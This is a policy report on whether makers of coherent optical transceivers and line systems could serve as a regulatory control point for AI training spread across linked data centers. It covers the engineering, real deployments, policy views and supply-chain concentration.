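# Coherent optical equipment makers as a control point for links between AI data centers

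## How data moves between AI sites, and where equipment makers come in

Data center interconnect is the industry's name for the links between separate data centers and the equipment that runs them. Cloud companies have long used these links to copy files between sites and carry customers' traffic, and they now also build them for AI. With enough capacity between two data centers in different towns or states, the chips in both can work on one training run, which is called cross-site training. One simple way to limit AI by law is to cap the computing power of any single facility (a site cap). Cross-site training complicates this approach because a site cap assumes that a large training run needs a large facility.

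Beyond short distances, the links depend on coherent transceivers, which send and recover data using the amplitude, phase and polarization of light. They also need line systems, which are the amplifiers, filters and switches along a fiber route. A few firms make this equipment, including Ciena, Nokia and Cisco in the West and Huawei, ZTE and FiberHome in China. A government that could control what those firms sell, or what their equipment reports, might gain control over cross-site training that a cap on buildings does not provide. Whether it could do so depends partly on engineering.

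### Why the chips must exchange updates

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, in a long series of small steps. In the usual arrangement, described in *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2024), many copies of the model run side by side on different groups of chips. Each copy processes its own share of the training data and computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would improve the model on that share. The copies then pool and average their gradients and apply the same update, so they start the next step identical. Engineers call this method data parallelism and the pooling operation an all-reduce.

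None of the GPUs (the chips most used for AI) can start the next step early. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of the company's cloud business, explains that one slow spot leaves the rest of the GPUs idle until it clears. Patel and colleagues say that a single chip running 10% slow makes the entire run 10% slower.

The procedure is the same when the copies sit in different cities. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives an example in which the sites form a ring. Each site passes part of its gradient to its neighbor, which adds its own figures and passes the sum on, until every site holds the complete total. With traffic running both ways around the ring, one exchange takes one round trip of the network, and each pair of neighbors transmits an amount of data equal to the size of the model. The sites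 can differ in size. In an example from Patel and colleagues, a campus with 75,000 chips takes a batch about three quarters as large as that of a campus with 100,000, and its results count for correspondingly less in the average.

Distance adds delay that suppliers can do little to reduce. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel through a kilometer of fiber, and Patel and colleagues calculate that a round trip between the US coasts takes 43 milliseconds, excluding equipment delay. Developers can buy more capacity, but how much a training run needs is in dispute, since low-communication training, in which sites exchange updates only rarely, needs far less.

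Epoch AI's example also shows how training across sites could get around a cap on the size of each site. It spreads a 10-gigawatt training run over 23 sites in the eastern half of the United States, each beside a power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. Every site would comply with a cap equivalent to one gigawatt per site, so the cap would not restrict the run. Epoch AI was writing about power shortages, and it expects developers to prefer a single large campus wherever they can get enough electricity for one. A legal cap would rule out that option and push them toward linking smaller sites over a network.

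Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* of "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a run into smaller workloads to avoid a regulator's notice. Their concern is with legal thresholds on the total computation in a run, which a developer could evade by spreading the work over several cloud providers to hide its size. A site cap would be easier to get around, because a developer could openly split a run between two permitted facilities without breaking any rule, unless the law counted linked sites as one.

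### From one switch to another

Gradient data sent between GPUs in two data centers 300 kilometers apart leaves the first GPU as an electrical signal, crosses the site's internal network and reaches a switch that connects the site to the outside. A coherent transceiver is plugged into one of the switch's ports. It contains a coherent DSP, a digital signal processor chip that adds redundant bits to the stream so that the far end can repair errors. The DSP then divides the stream into small groups of bits. Each group becomes one symbol, a brief state of the light, and a modulator imprints the symbols on a steady laser beam.

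A symbol can hold several bits because the modulator sets both the strength of the light wave (amplitude) and its timing within the cycle (phase). The common format 16QAM permits 16 combinations of the two, so each symbol carries 4 bits. Light also has a polarization, the direction in which the wave oscillates, and two beams with perpendicular polarizations can share a fiber, each carrying its own symbols.

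The data rate follows from this. OIF's *Implementation Agreement for 800ZR Coherent Interfaces* (2024) sets the figures for a widely used type of transceiver; OIF is an industry association whose members agree on specifications so that their products work together. An 800ZR transmitter sends about 118.2 billion symbols a second:

118.2 billion symbols per second × 4 bits × 2 polarizations ≈ 945.6 gigabits per second

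Of this, about 17 gigabits per second are used for known symbols and markers that help the receiver lock on to the signal, and about 123 for error correction. The remaining 806 or so are enough for one 800-gigabit Ethernet connection and a little overhead.

All of that travels on one wavelength, a single color of light. Next the bit reaches a multiplexer, which combines the beams from many transceivers, each tuned to a slightly different color, onto the same fiber. Engineers count fibers in pairs, one for each direction. In a presentation to the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, Ciena described an actual AI link with hundreds of fiber pairs, each carrying 51.2 terabits per second over 64 wavelengths of 800 gigabits per second.

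The light fades as it travels, so amplifiers are placed along the route, usually about 80 kilometers apart; Patel and colleagues give a range of 60 to 100. On a 300-kilometer route, the bit would pass through about three of them. The amplifiers work on the light directly and boost every wavelength at once. After about every third amplifier, an equalizer evens out the strength of the different wavelengths. JSA's *LSC Supports AI Innovation With New Dark Fiber Route* describes a line with spacing in this range, which is under construction for a large cloud tenant, among others. It runs 500 miles between St. Louis and Tulsa, and its eight amplifier sites divide it into nine stretches of about 90 kilometers each.

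These sites are often small buildings in remote places. Meta (2025) points out that the whole intercity route fails if one of them fails, and that the route can't grow if one of them has no room to grow. An amplifier never turns the light into electronic data, so on a simple route the operator's own equipment handles the data as bits only at the two ends.

At the far end, a demultiplexer separates the colors, and the receiver mixes the incoming beam with light from its own laser, tuned to almost exactly the same frequency. Mixing the two beams reveals the phase of the incoming wave as well as its strength, whereas a simple light detector measures only strength. Fast converters turn the result into numbers, and the second transceiver's DSP starts to correct the distortion the fiber caused.

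*Digital Signal Processing for Optical Communications and Networks I* (2017) covers three kinds of signal damage that the DSP has to undo. The first is chromatic dispersion, in which different frequencies travel at slightly different speeds, so each symbol spreads out and overlaps its neighbors. At 2,400 picoseconds per nanometer, the upper limit OIF sets for an 800ZR link, each symbol spreads across about 270 others, by a rough calculation. The DSP reverses this with a digital filter. The second involves polarization. Small irregularities in the glass delay one polarization relative to the other, and the fiber rotates both as it warms, cools or vibrates. An adaptive filter tracks these changes continuously. The third is phase noise from the two lasers, which are never perfectly steady. The chip estimates this noise and removes it.

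Error correction then repairs most of the bits that are still wrong. OIF's target is one error in a million billion bits, or about one every 20 minutes at 800 gigabits per second. The repaired stream enters the second switch as ordinary Ethernet traffic, and the bit goes on to its GPU.

### Three products that news reports confuse

Reports on trade in "optical modules" or "transceivers" often don't distinguish between three kinds of equipment that have different uses and mostly different reach.

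Short-reach modules, which connect switches and servers inside a data center, are not coherent. Most encode data only in the brightness of the light, using four levels to carry 2 bits per symbol, and reach high speeds by using many fibers in parallel. An 800-gigabit module often sends only 100 gigabits per second down each of eight fiber pairs, which is cheap over a hundred meters but would waste a lot of fiber over a hundred kilometers. The 800-gigabit products cited in *ACOS* (2026), a paper on optical switches for training clusters, have reaches of 100 meters, 500 meters and 2 kilometers. Ciena (2026) expects non-coherent modules to keep dominating below 500 meters, but it also promotes "coherent-lite", a simplified coherent design, for campus distances, so the boundary between the two technologies is moving.

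Pluggable coherent modules fit a coherent transceiver, including its DSP, into a case that slides into a switch or router. The oldest widely used standard, 400ZR, covers links of up to 120 kilometers with amplification, according to OIF. The equipment maker Juniper rates its 400ZR module for less than 40 kilometers without amplification. In a data sheet updated in July 2026, Cisco rates its 800ZR modules for up to 120 kilometers with amplification and up to 75 without it. Its longer-range version, 800G ZR+, reaches more than 1,000 kilometers over an amplified line. Two years earlier, Patel and colleagues put the range of the whole family at 120 to 500 kilometers.

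A pluggable coherent module can have the same shape as a short-reach one and fit the same port. A trade rule based on shape or data rate would therefore cover both. To cover only equipment for links between sites, a regulator would have to define it by its optics.

Long-haul systems have their own chassis, in a rack separate from the switches. Their main component is the transponder, which takes in ordinary data connections and sends out a coherent signal. It has more space and electrical power than a pluggable module, so it can use more elaborate signals. Patel and colleagues cite formats with 12 bits per symbol on good fiber, compared with 8 for most pluggables, counting both polarizations. Converge Digest, a trade publication, lists a 1.6-terabit version of Waveserver, Ciena's chassis product, beside the company's 800-gigabit pluggables. Long-haul systems serve routes of hundreds to thousands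 of kilometers. On the longest routes, a regenerator has to convert the light to an electrical signal partway and retransmit it as light.

Buyers purchase the line system separately, and it can carry traffic from both pluggable modules and transponders. Short routes may not need one. According to Cisco, two sites up to about 75 kilometers apart can connect with a module at each end and a bare fiber between them, so a control on amplifiers alone would not cover these links. On longer routes, AI traffic is changing the equipment. Ciena estimated in its ITU presentation that a network of 20 petabits per second (20,000 terabits) would need 22 huts of conventional amplifiers at an amplifier site. The company is selling a denser design meant to fit in one hut.

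### Links that companies now build for AI

Cross-site training began over fairly short distances. Patel and colleagues reported in 2024 that Google had trained its Gemini 1 Ultra model across several data centers. They described Google sites around Omaha and Council Bluffs, about 15 miles from one another, and another site about 50 miles away in Lincoln. Kryś and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was also trained at more than one site, though neither company has published the distances. Epoch AI mentions a test over a longer distance, in which the chip company Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

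Microsoft has built the best-known company network for this purpose. On November 12, 2025, it announced that its new Fairwater data center in Atlanta was connected to the first Fairwater site, in Wisconsin, which GeekWire puts roughly 700 miles away. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility. The company joined the sites with a dedicated optical network, separate from its ordinary cloud traffic, and says it added over 120,000 miles of fiber across the United States in a year. Microsoft says it put the second site so far from the first, despite the importance of fast exchange, because its land and electricity needs make it necessary to spread the work.

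Microsoft says the sites can support one training job together. It also says the network can shift many kinds of work, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, to wherever chips are free. Microsoft does not name a model it trained across both sites in either announcement. The network is firm evidence that a large developer will pay for such links, but weaker evidence of how tightly the two sites work together in any one run.

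A smaller case has more exact figures, all from the vendors. WhiteFiber, which rents out GPUs, connected two data centers in Georgia that are 83 kilometers apart. DriveNets' *Scale-across AI*, a case study by the network's supplier, calls it the first commercial long-distance deployment of its kind. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) gives the capacity as 136 terabits per second, equal to 170 wavelengths of 800 gigabits, and the round trip as 0.9 milliseconds. Light's travel time through the fiber accounts for about 0.8 milliseconds of that. "Scale across" in these titles is the industry's term for running one AI job over several sites.

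Equipment makers' orders reflect the same demand. IEEE ComSoc's *AI infrastructure investments drive demand for Ciena’s products including 800G coherent optics* (2025) reports that in June 2025 a global cloud provider chose Ciena's 800-gigabit pluggables and line system to connect regional clusters of GPUs. Jimmy Yu, an analyst at the research firm Dell'Oro, said it was the first such contract he had heard of for GPU clusters more than 100 kilometers apart. A year later, Fierce Network's *Ciena reports Q2 2026 revenue of $1.57B, up 40% YoY* reported the first order for Ciena's denser amplifier system, also from a very large cloud company.

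### Export control, licensing and built-in reporting

A government that wanted to act through the makers of this equipment could use three levers, which differ in whom they bind and when.

An export control requires a company to obtain a government license before it sends listed goods, software or know-how abroad. The United States can apply one to a product, or to a customer through its Entity List, which names foreign organizations to which exports of US-controlled items need a license. Its foreign direct product rule extends controls to goods that foreign firms make with American technology or tools. Export controls can slow the construction of links in another country, but they cannot enforce a site cap at home, because nothing leaves the country if Microsoft buys American equipment to link data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta. Kryś and colleagues suggest giving networking equipment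 more attention in export controls, but they mean the connections between chips within a server, not the equipment used on fiber routes.

Licensing of sales or use also applies within a country. Under a sales license, a maker would need approval before delivering, for example, more than a set amount of coherent capacity to the operator of an AI data center. Under a use license, the operator would need a permit before switching on a link between two AI sites. A use license fits a site cap more closely, because the regulator could treat linked sites as one facility when deciding on the permit. However, the regulator would also have to find undeclared links.

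Juniper requires customers to have a software license to use 800ZR modules in its devices. This license is a contract between seller and buyer, not a government permit, but it shows that makers already attach conditions to the use of coherent modules after the sale.

With built-in reporting, equipment would record facts about its use, which might include where a module is, which module it is connected to, or how much data it carries, and send them to the maker or a regulator. A device could sign the record cryptographically to make it hard to forge, a technique called attestation. Coherent modules already take many measurements because the DSP needs them to work. Juniper's 400ZR module, for example, reports temperature, optical power, error rates and chromatic dispersion, among other readings. Dispersion increases with the length of the fiber, so it gives a rough idea of that length unless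 something on the route compensates for it. Network operators currently use these readings to find faults.

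## Four views on governing the links through their makers

Nobody appears to have proposed regulating optical equipment makers to limit AI training, though the searches behind this finding covered the web and research papers, not the news. Governments do act on optical suppliers for other reasons. In August 2026, The Next Web's *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres* reported that the US Federal Communications Commission was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese optical transceivers. The ban is a response to American dependence on Chinese suppliers and mainly concerns modules used inside data centers.

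The closest published work deals with international agreements to restrict AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals for such agreements. Five of the eight include limits on bandwidth or latency (the delay in sending data). The paper classes these limits as controls on what a chip can do, alongside remote off-switches and caps on a chip's speed, and not as limits on the links between sites.

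The survey's supply-side categories are about chips and computing services. They include export controls on chips and on the machines that make them, caps on chip production, inspections of chip factories, registries of chip locations, and limits on cloud access for countries outside the agreement. None covers optical equipment, though one proposal to control exports of chips other than AI chips could in principle include coherent DSPs. Koopmanschap and Barten left out papers that introduce only a single policy, so a paper devoted to optical makers could exist without appearing in their survey.

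This literature and the debate over chip exports nevertheless contain arguments for four views. Two favor working through the makers, one to restrict sales and the other to learn which sites have fast links. This report assembles both from related arguments, and no one named below holds either in full. The other two, which are easier to attribute, are the objections that China can make the equipment itself and that governments should monitor chips and sites instead of links.

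### Restrict sales, as governments do with AI chips

The case for restricting sales rests on the same reasoning as chip controls. Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) make the general case for governing AI through computing power, which developers need and governments already use as a lever. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how few producers the chip supply chain has. Only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that frontier AI chips need. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this concentration would let governments track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data center, or halt production if tracking failed.

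The controls on memory chips also show how a government can reach producers abroad. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains that the United States requires a license to export high-bandwidth memory to China and refuses it by default. Two of the three makers are South Korean, and an ordinary control on American exports would have stopped only Micron, so Washington applied the foreign direct product rule to cover the other two.

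For links between data centers, the argument is that ordinary cross-site training needs far more capacity than a public internet connection offers, and that beyond short distances only coherent transceivers and line systems can supply it. A few firms make this equipment, and the main Western ones are in the United States or allied countries. If those governments can refuse or license the sales, they can decide which AI sites get fast links, much as they now decide who gets advanced chips.

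Several sources support parts of this. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on national control of AI systems, lists transceivers, spectrum and power as the ultimate limits on AI traffic between sites. Anthropic, the AI developer, credits existing US controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment with helping to establish America's lead in AI, and has urged the administration to build on them. The suggestion by Kryś and colleagues about networking inside servers is similar but narrower.

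US rules already affect optical equipment indirectly. According to TrendForce's *Optical Interconnect Supply Chain Restructuring and Opportunities*, US controls have expanded from individual chips to whole AI computing systems. Exporters of optical interconnect products face a review of the end use and of the system the products will join, although the controls do not ban the products as standalone items. A rule on coherent equipment for AI sites could extend that practice, since officials would already be checking what the optics are for.

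Restricting coherent transceivers would constrain a developer less than restricting AI chips, however, because a developer without chips has no comparable way to train a large model. Without the transceivers, it would still have its chips and lose only the usual method of combining distant sites. It could build one larger site, unless a site cap forbids that, or turn to low-communication training. The restriction would therefore have most of its effect when combined with a site cap.

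Coherent transceivers are also less closely tied to AI than AI chips are. Developers and cloud companies buy AI chips for AI, but the same transceiver can carry gradients, backup files or telephone calls. A regulator deciding on a sale would have to judge the buyer's purpose, and a telecom operator could later lease the link to someone else. Chip controls have a similar problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) says that the licensing conditions on Nvidia's H200 chips are hard to audit and enforce once the chips are in China.

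### Use the makers to find linked sites

One view is that governments should use the makers as a source of information and leave their sales alone. A regulator enforcing a site cap could let developers build whatever links they like and count linked sites as one facility, as long as it knew which sites have links and roughly how large the links are. The makers could help because an operator has to buy the equipment from someone, the seller has a record of the sale, and the modules measure the fiber they are using. A duty to report would also cost a maker less than a lost sale and give its customers less reason to switch suppliers.

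Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, come close to the part about sales records. They suggest that governments analyze customs data for surges in imports of key AI hardware beyond what a country's declared facilities could need. Banks could flag large or unusual purchases, as they now report suspected money laundering. They also cite Blue Lantern, a US program in which the State Department checks buyers of defense goods before it issues a license, before shipment and after delivery. Their hardware examples are mostly GPUs, and they don't mention optical makers. But they say a treaty might set a "networking limit" for data centers, and customs or sales records for network equipment would be one way to check it.

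Regulators need better information to find hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping known chips within the rules, tracking new ones, and finding hidden ones. They conclude that the last is the most likely to fail as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls. Satellites can reliably spot data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A site with 1,000 of these chips has cooling equipment like a hospital's or supermarket's, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-meter container. A record of unusually large optical purchases might point to such ordinary-looking sites if they use fast links.

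The fiber itself may reveal such sites. *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, published by Transformer in March 2025, argues that even if a developer made every site small enough to escape notice, it would still have to join them with huge amounts of fiber, and the construction would be easy to track. The article draws on interviews with the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz. Epoch AI agrees that computing power remains easy to track when it is spread over many large data centers on a dedicated fiber network. Its example of a 10-gigawatt training run would need a 4,800-kilometer network.

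Much of the fiber a developer needs may already be in the ground, though. Kryś and colleagues point to the vast amount of dark fiber in the United States, meaning cable that is installed but unused. A developer that leases dark fiber may need little or no digging, but it still needs transceivers at the ends and, on longer routes, amplifiers in between. This is a good reason to look at equipment makers, whose records could reveal a new link on old fiber that monitoring construction would miss.

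Heim and Pilz point to data center operators as a simpler source of information, which makes the equipment makers less necessary. They told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own data centers that could supply a frontier training run, even one spread over several locations. A government could track those companies' chip purchases. Firms that rent out computing power already collect data on their customers' network traffic, and could share it to stop customers from hiding a large run by dividing it among providers. If the operators are this few and willing to cooperate, a regulator could ask them which sites they have connected. Equipment records would then serve mainly to check their answers.

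Others would put the monitoring equipment at the data center. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) treats a data center's connection to the outside world as the chokepoint for checking what a cluster does. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, considers network taps, devices that copy samples of the data passing through a connection. Taps farther from the chips are easier to install but reveal less, and operators may encrypt the data. Neither approach relies on the optical equipment's maker, but both need access to the site, which a government may not have in another country.

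In the dispute over Chinese modules, the market research firm Cignal AI (2026) argued that transceivers, unlike the network equipment Huawei sells, have no external management connection. Cignal AI was answering fears of Chinese spying, but its argument is also an objection to having the equipment itself report to a regulator. A module would need the switch it is plugged into, or some other device, to pass on its readings, and the operator controls that device.

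### China can supply its own links

According to this objection, a few Western firms matter, but controlling them would not achieve much. The Chinese firms Huawei, ZTE and FiberHome also make coherent equipment, and China has no reason to deny it to Chinese developers at Washington's request. A Chinese developer refused by Ciena or Nokia could buy from one of these firms instead, and perhaps a developer in a third country could too. The controls would then restrict only developers in the states that imposed them, while their rivals continued to link sites.

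The argument that any single point of control will be circumvented is common in the debate on chips, but no one has published it about coherent equipment and AI training. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (April 2026) supports it by citing widespread smuggling through third countries, gains in AI performance that come from better algorithms instead of more hardware, and Huawei's Mate60 Pro, a phone released in 2023 despite American controls on 5G technology. The paper recommends several layers of control, such as thresholds on training compute, limits on access to models, and identity checks for cloud customers, because an adversary would find it harder to get around all of them at once.

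The Institute for Security and Technology adds that Beijing can help its own suppliers by approving imports of American chips selectively, or by making approval conditional on buying domestic alternatives. If China did the same with optical equipment, Western makers would lose Chinese customers before any Western government refused a sale, and the threat of refusal would be weaker.

This reasoning should apply more strongly to optics than to chips if Chinese makers of coherent equipment are closer to the leading edge than Chinese chipmakers are, which is an empirical question. The evidence on chips is also more mixed than the conclusion suggests. Chatham House accepts that export controls limit the computing resources of Chinese companies, even though they did not stop DeepSeek from releasing a strong and inexpensive model.

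Having domestic makers may not make China independent of foreign suppliers. Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) reports that Chinese module makers rely on signal-processor chips from the American companies Broadcom and Marvell, and on lasers and other optical chips from American and Japanese firms. Its figures cover data center modules in general, most of which are short-reach, so they may not describe the supply chain of a Chinese coherent system. They still suggest that a control on a component might work where a control on the finished product could not, as with the American rule on high-bandwidth memory.

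American data centers also depend on Chinese suppliers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026) notes that two Chinese firms, Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink, supply most of the high-speed optical transceivers inside them. If one government uses optical equipment as a chokepoint, another may be able to do the same.

The objection is serious for an export control intended to slow Chinese AI, and for an international agreement that China does not join. It is weaker against a domestic license for links between American data centers, because the regulator can apply the license to the operator, whatever brand of equipment the operator buys. The remaining worry is that American developers would be at a competitive disadvantage, because they would accept a limit that Chinese developers did not have.

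### Track chips and inspect sites instead

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) states the rival approach most directly, and one of its appendices is titled "Track AI Chips, Not Data Centers". The paper starts by arguing that sites are hard to find, because a state could spread a forbidden run over many clusters of 5,000 chips. Each cluster would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centers worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, so clusters of this size would not stand out.

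They add that chips are closer to what an AI agreement is meant to regulate. More than 80% of data center electricity goes to work other than AI, and many large sites hold sensitive government systems that no state would want foreign inspectors to see. An inspector admitted to such a site would still have to ask whether it held AI chips and what they were used for. The chip supply chain is also narrow enough that a regulator could watch it, since fewer than 20 factories make the relevant chips.

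Scher and Thiergart direct this argument at data centers, but it also applies to links. Fiber and coherent equipment carry all kinds of traffic, so monitoring them would cover many links that have nothing to do with AI. A developer might also manage with ordinary connections that nobody would notice. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that training over many sites will work with minimal loss, so rules have to reach small data centers as well as large ones. They chose this pessimistic assumption so that their plans will hold up if it proves true, and they do not present it as a finding.

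*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates training across sites that each have computing power equal to at most 16 H100 chips and a consumer internet connection of 100 megabits per second with a 100-millisecond delay. The sites use low-communication training and compress their updates. Rahman estimates that 34 such sites, with about $31 million of hardware, could carry out 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers. At that scale, the slow connections roughly triple the cost compared with training in one place. Reaching 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in California's AI safety law, would take 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion.

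If these estimates are right, restricting coherent equipment would make training across sites more expensive but would not prevent a determined developer from doing it. However, the simulation extrapolates from smaller published experiments, and its totals include much wasted computation. Each tiny site can hold only a model of limited size, which the run then trains for longer than is efficient. Rahman calculates that the run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would yield a model no better than one trained efficiently at a single site with about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Larger sites would reduce this loss, and a site cap would probably allow sites far larger than 16 chips.

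Actual training runs have lagged behind the simulation. Epoch AI found that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing power of leading models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. The gap may be due as much to the startups' small budgets as to the limits of the method. Transformer's article says that reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks, needs fewer exchanges between chips than the initial training on text. As developers spend more on reinforcement learning, fast links may become less necessary.

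Advocates of chip tracking propose a full set of other controls. Rahman recommends whistleblower programs, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and registration of clusters above certain levels of computing power or memory. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher and colleagues propose a treaty. To prepare for it, governments would start tracking AI chips and keep chip development and supply chains within a small group of countries. Harack and colleagues also focus their checks on chips, because a physical object is easier to control than data or algorithms.

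To enforce a site cap, a regulator would need to know whether two groups of chips are working together, which the chips' locations do not reveal. In Epoch AI's example, a regulator could have a perfect list of the chips at all 23 sites and still not know that they shared one training run. Scher and Thiergart's answer is what they call compute accounting, in which each data center keeps a register of its chips' work, inspectors check samples of it, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run. This would work without knowledge of the links, but it requires much more access to the developer's business than a list of optical equipment does.

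Chip tracking and control of network equipment are also compatible. Scher and Thiergart favor limits on bandwidth between small groups of chips inside data centers, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin have since tried such limits in a small prototype (*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, 2026). To support these limits, Scher and Thiergart would monitor the supply chain for interconnect equipment so that no one could tamper with the approved low-speed parts. They also say that watching data centers may be enough for domestic regulation, where the operator is less likely to be a state hiding its work. They prefer chip tracking more strongly for a treaty between rivals than for a site cap that one country imposes on its own companies.

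### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about facts, starting with how concentrated the supply is. Restricting sales requires a small group of cooperating governments to have authority over nearly all the suppliers a developer could use. Monitoring can tolerate a few gaps, but each supplier that doesn't report leaves some links unmonitored. Concentration may differ between finished systems, coherent DSPs and lasers, and the most concentrated stage would be the natural place for a control.

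The quantity of equipment matters just as much, and estimates of it vary widely. WhiteFiber's link in Georgia has more than a million times the capacity of the connection that Rahman assumes for each site. Sellers and regulators would easily notice the orders if serious training needs a link like the one in Georgia. But if a capacity near Rahman's figure is enough, a license requirement for coherent equipment would burden ordinary customers and miss the developers it was meant for.

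Monitoring also depends on trustworthy reporting. Sales records show what a company bought, which may differ from what it later installed or moved. Readings from the equipment would be more useful, but only if an operator with a motive to hide a link could not switch them off or falsify them.

How much Chinese capability matters depends on whether Chinese firms can match Western data rates in sufficient volume without Western components, and on whether developers outside China could buy from them. The existence of Huawei's optical business does little to answer either question.

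Even a control that worked would reduce the makers' sales and cause delays for cloud companies and telecom operators, including many that train no AI models. Cignal AI argues that China could retaliate by withholding materials and parts that optical manufacturers everywhere need, and that the United States would have few ways to respond.

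## How concentrated the supply of coherent equipment is

Huawei, Ciena, Nokia and ZTE together took over 80% of the world's revenue from optical transport systems in the year to March 2026, according to an estimate by the research firm Dell'Oro (Signal Integrity Journal, 2026). These systems include long-haul and city-scale equipment for telecom and cloud companies. Huawei and ZTE are Chinese, so a buyer refused by both Ciena and Nokia would still have two large suppliers. The leaders in pluggable coherent modules, Marvell and Cisco's subsidiary Acacia, are both American. The number of firms that would have to refuse a buyer to cut off its supply therefore differs between layers of the supply chain.

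### Designers of coherent DSPs

Every coherent transceiver needs a coherent DSP, and few companies can design one. Cignal AI's *Tracking the Coherent DSP Supply Chain 2026* (2026) describes two markets. For long-haul equipment, system makers such as Ciena, Huawei and Nokia design their own DSPs, and Cignal AI expects this to continue. For pluggable modules, Acacia and Marvell dominated at 400 gigabits per second. Ciena and Nokia are now competing with them at 800 gigabits, and Cignal AI forecasts that makers will ship more than 200,000 ports at that speed in 2026.

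Japan has a designer at the same level. In *Distributed Fiber Monitoring on a Coherent DSP ASIC*, Sasai, Nakajima and colleagues (2026), all at the telecom company NTT, describe an 800-gigabit DSP in a pluggable module. They ran it over links of up to 1,005 kilometers. That makes at least five designers outside China: three American, one Finnish and one Japanese.

A sixth company, the California startup Retym, is trying to enter. It came out of secrecy in March 2025 with more than $180 million in funding, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI datacenter infrastructure company Retym launches alongside $75M raise* (2025). Retym was founded in 2021, according to Clarke's *Datacenter chip startup Retym emerges with US$180 million*, so it spent about four years on development before announcing itself. Investors' willingness to fund a newcomer suggests that the barrier to entry is high but not absolute,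 though it doesn't show that Retym can deliver in volume.

### Foundries, lasers and modulators

The designers depend on other companies' factories to make their DSPs. Cignal AI explains that higher symbol rates require more logic on the chip, and therefore the latest manufacturing processes. In 2023, the optical networking publication Gazettabyte reported that Nokia, Infinera, Fujitsu and Acacia had high-end DSPs on 5-nanometer processes, and that Ciena was the first to describe one at 3 nanometers. Marvell (2026) announced the first 2-nanometer DSP in March of that year, with samples due in the second half.

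TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, so the newest coherent DSPs very probably depend on it. Samsung and Intel also have advanced processes, but a designer would have to rework its chip to move to either. By number of suppliers alone, chip fabrication is the most concentrated layer of the supply chain, because TSMC could halt most new production by refusing orders.

It would also be hard to control links between AI sites through a foundry. A foundry sells to the chip's designer and has no dealings with the company that eventually installs the module. It could stop serving a particular designer, but it could not tell whether a DSP was going to an AI campus or a telephone network.

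The small number of chips needed also weakens the control point. If a silicon wafer yielded 100 working DSPs, a cautious assumption, 2,000 wafers would cover all 200,000 ports in Cignal AI's forecast. A large factory processes tens of thousands of wafers a month. A government that wanted its own supply could therefore rely on a small production line with poor yields, or stockpile several years' worth of chips before a control took effect.

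A transceiver also needs a steady, tunable laser, a modulator and a receiver. Cignal AI says most high-end lasers come from outside China, and it names four American companies among the main non-Chinese suppliers of laser parts: Broadcom, Lumentum, Applied Optoelectronics and the company Coherent. That assessment covers modules used inside data centers, which mostly use a different kind of laser, so it is only a rough guide to the coherent market. Lumentum and Coherent also sell tunable lasers.

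System makers have some protection if a supplier at this layer refuses to sell. Nokia's *Coherent Digital Signal Processors* describes an 800-gigabit DSP that is available with Nokia's own optical assembly or for use with another firm's. Acacia's *Reduce Overall Costs with Next Generation Coherent Technology* describes modules with silicon-based optics, while other makers build modulators from indium phosphide. Because either material works, no single group of modulator suppliers can block the whole industry, although the lasers still need indium phosphide.

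### Pluggable modules

Non-Chinese firms dominate the supply of coherent modules. Cignal AI lists Marvell, Acacia and Ciena for the 400-gigabit generation and adds Nokia for 800 gigabits. It says all four have their modules made outside China.

The market for optical components used inside data centers is nearly the reverse, with Chinese companies earning about 60% of revenue. Innolight earned $2.6 billion of a $7.7 billion market in the first quarter of 2026, or 34%. Innolight, Eoptolink and HG Genuine together held 51%.

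The two findings are consistent because the two businesses require different skills. Success in short-reach modules depends on assembling and testing them in enormous numbers, and Cignal AI identifies this capacity, more than the supply of lasers, as what Western makers lack. The hard part of making coherent modules has been the DSP, and the leading makers are the firms that design one.

A large customer's requirements can further reduce the number of eligible suppliers. Cignal AI reports that Marvell's first 800-gigabit DSP lacked a signal format from OpenROADM, an industry specification for mixing different makers' equipment. Meta's early orders will therefore go to Cisco, Ciena and Nokia. Marvell has revised the chip, but Cignal AI is unsure whether the company can catch up.

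### Amplifiers, line systems and complete systems

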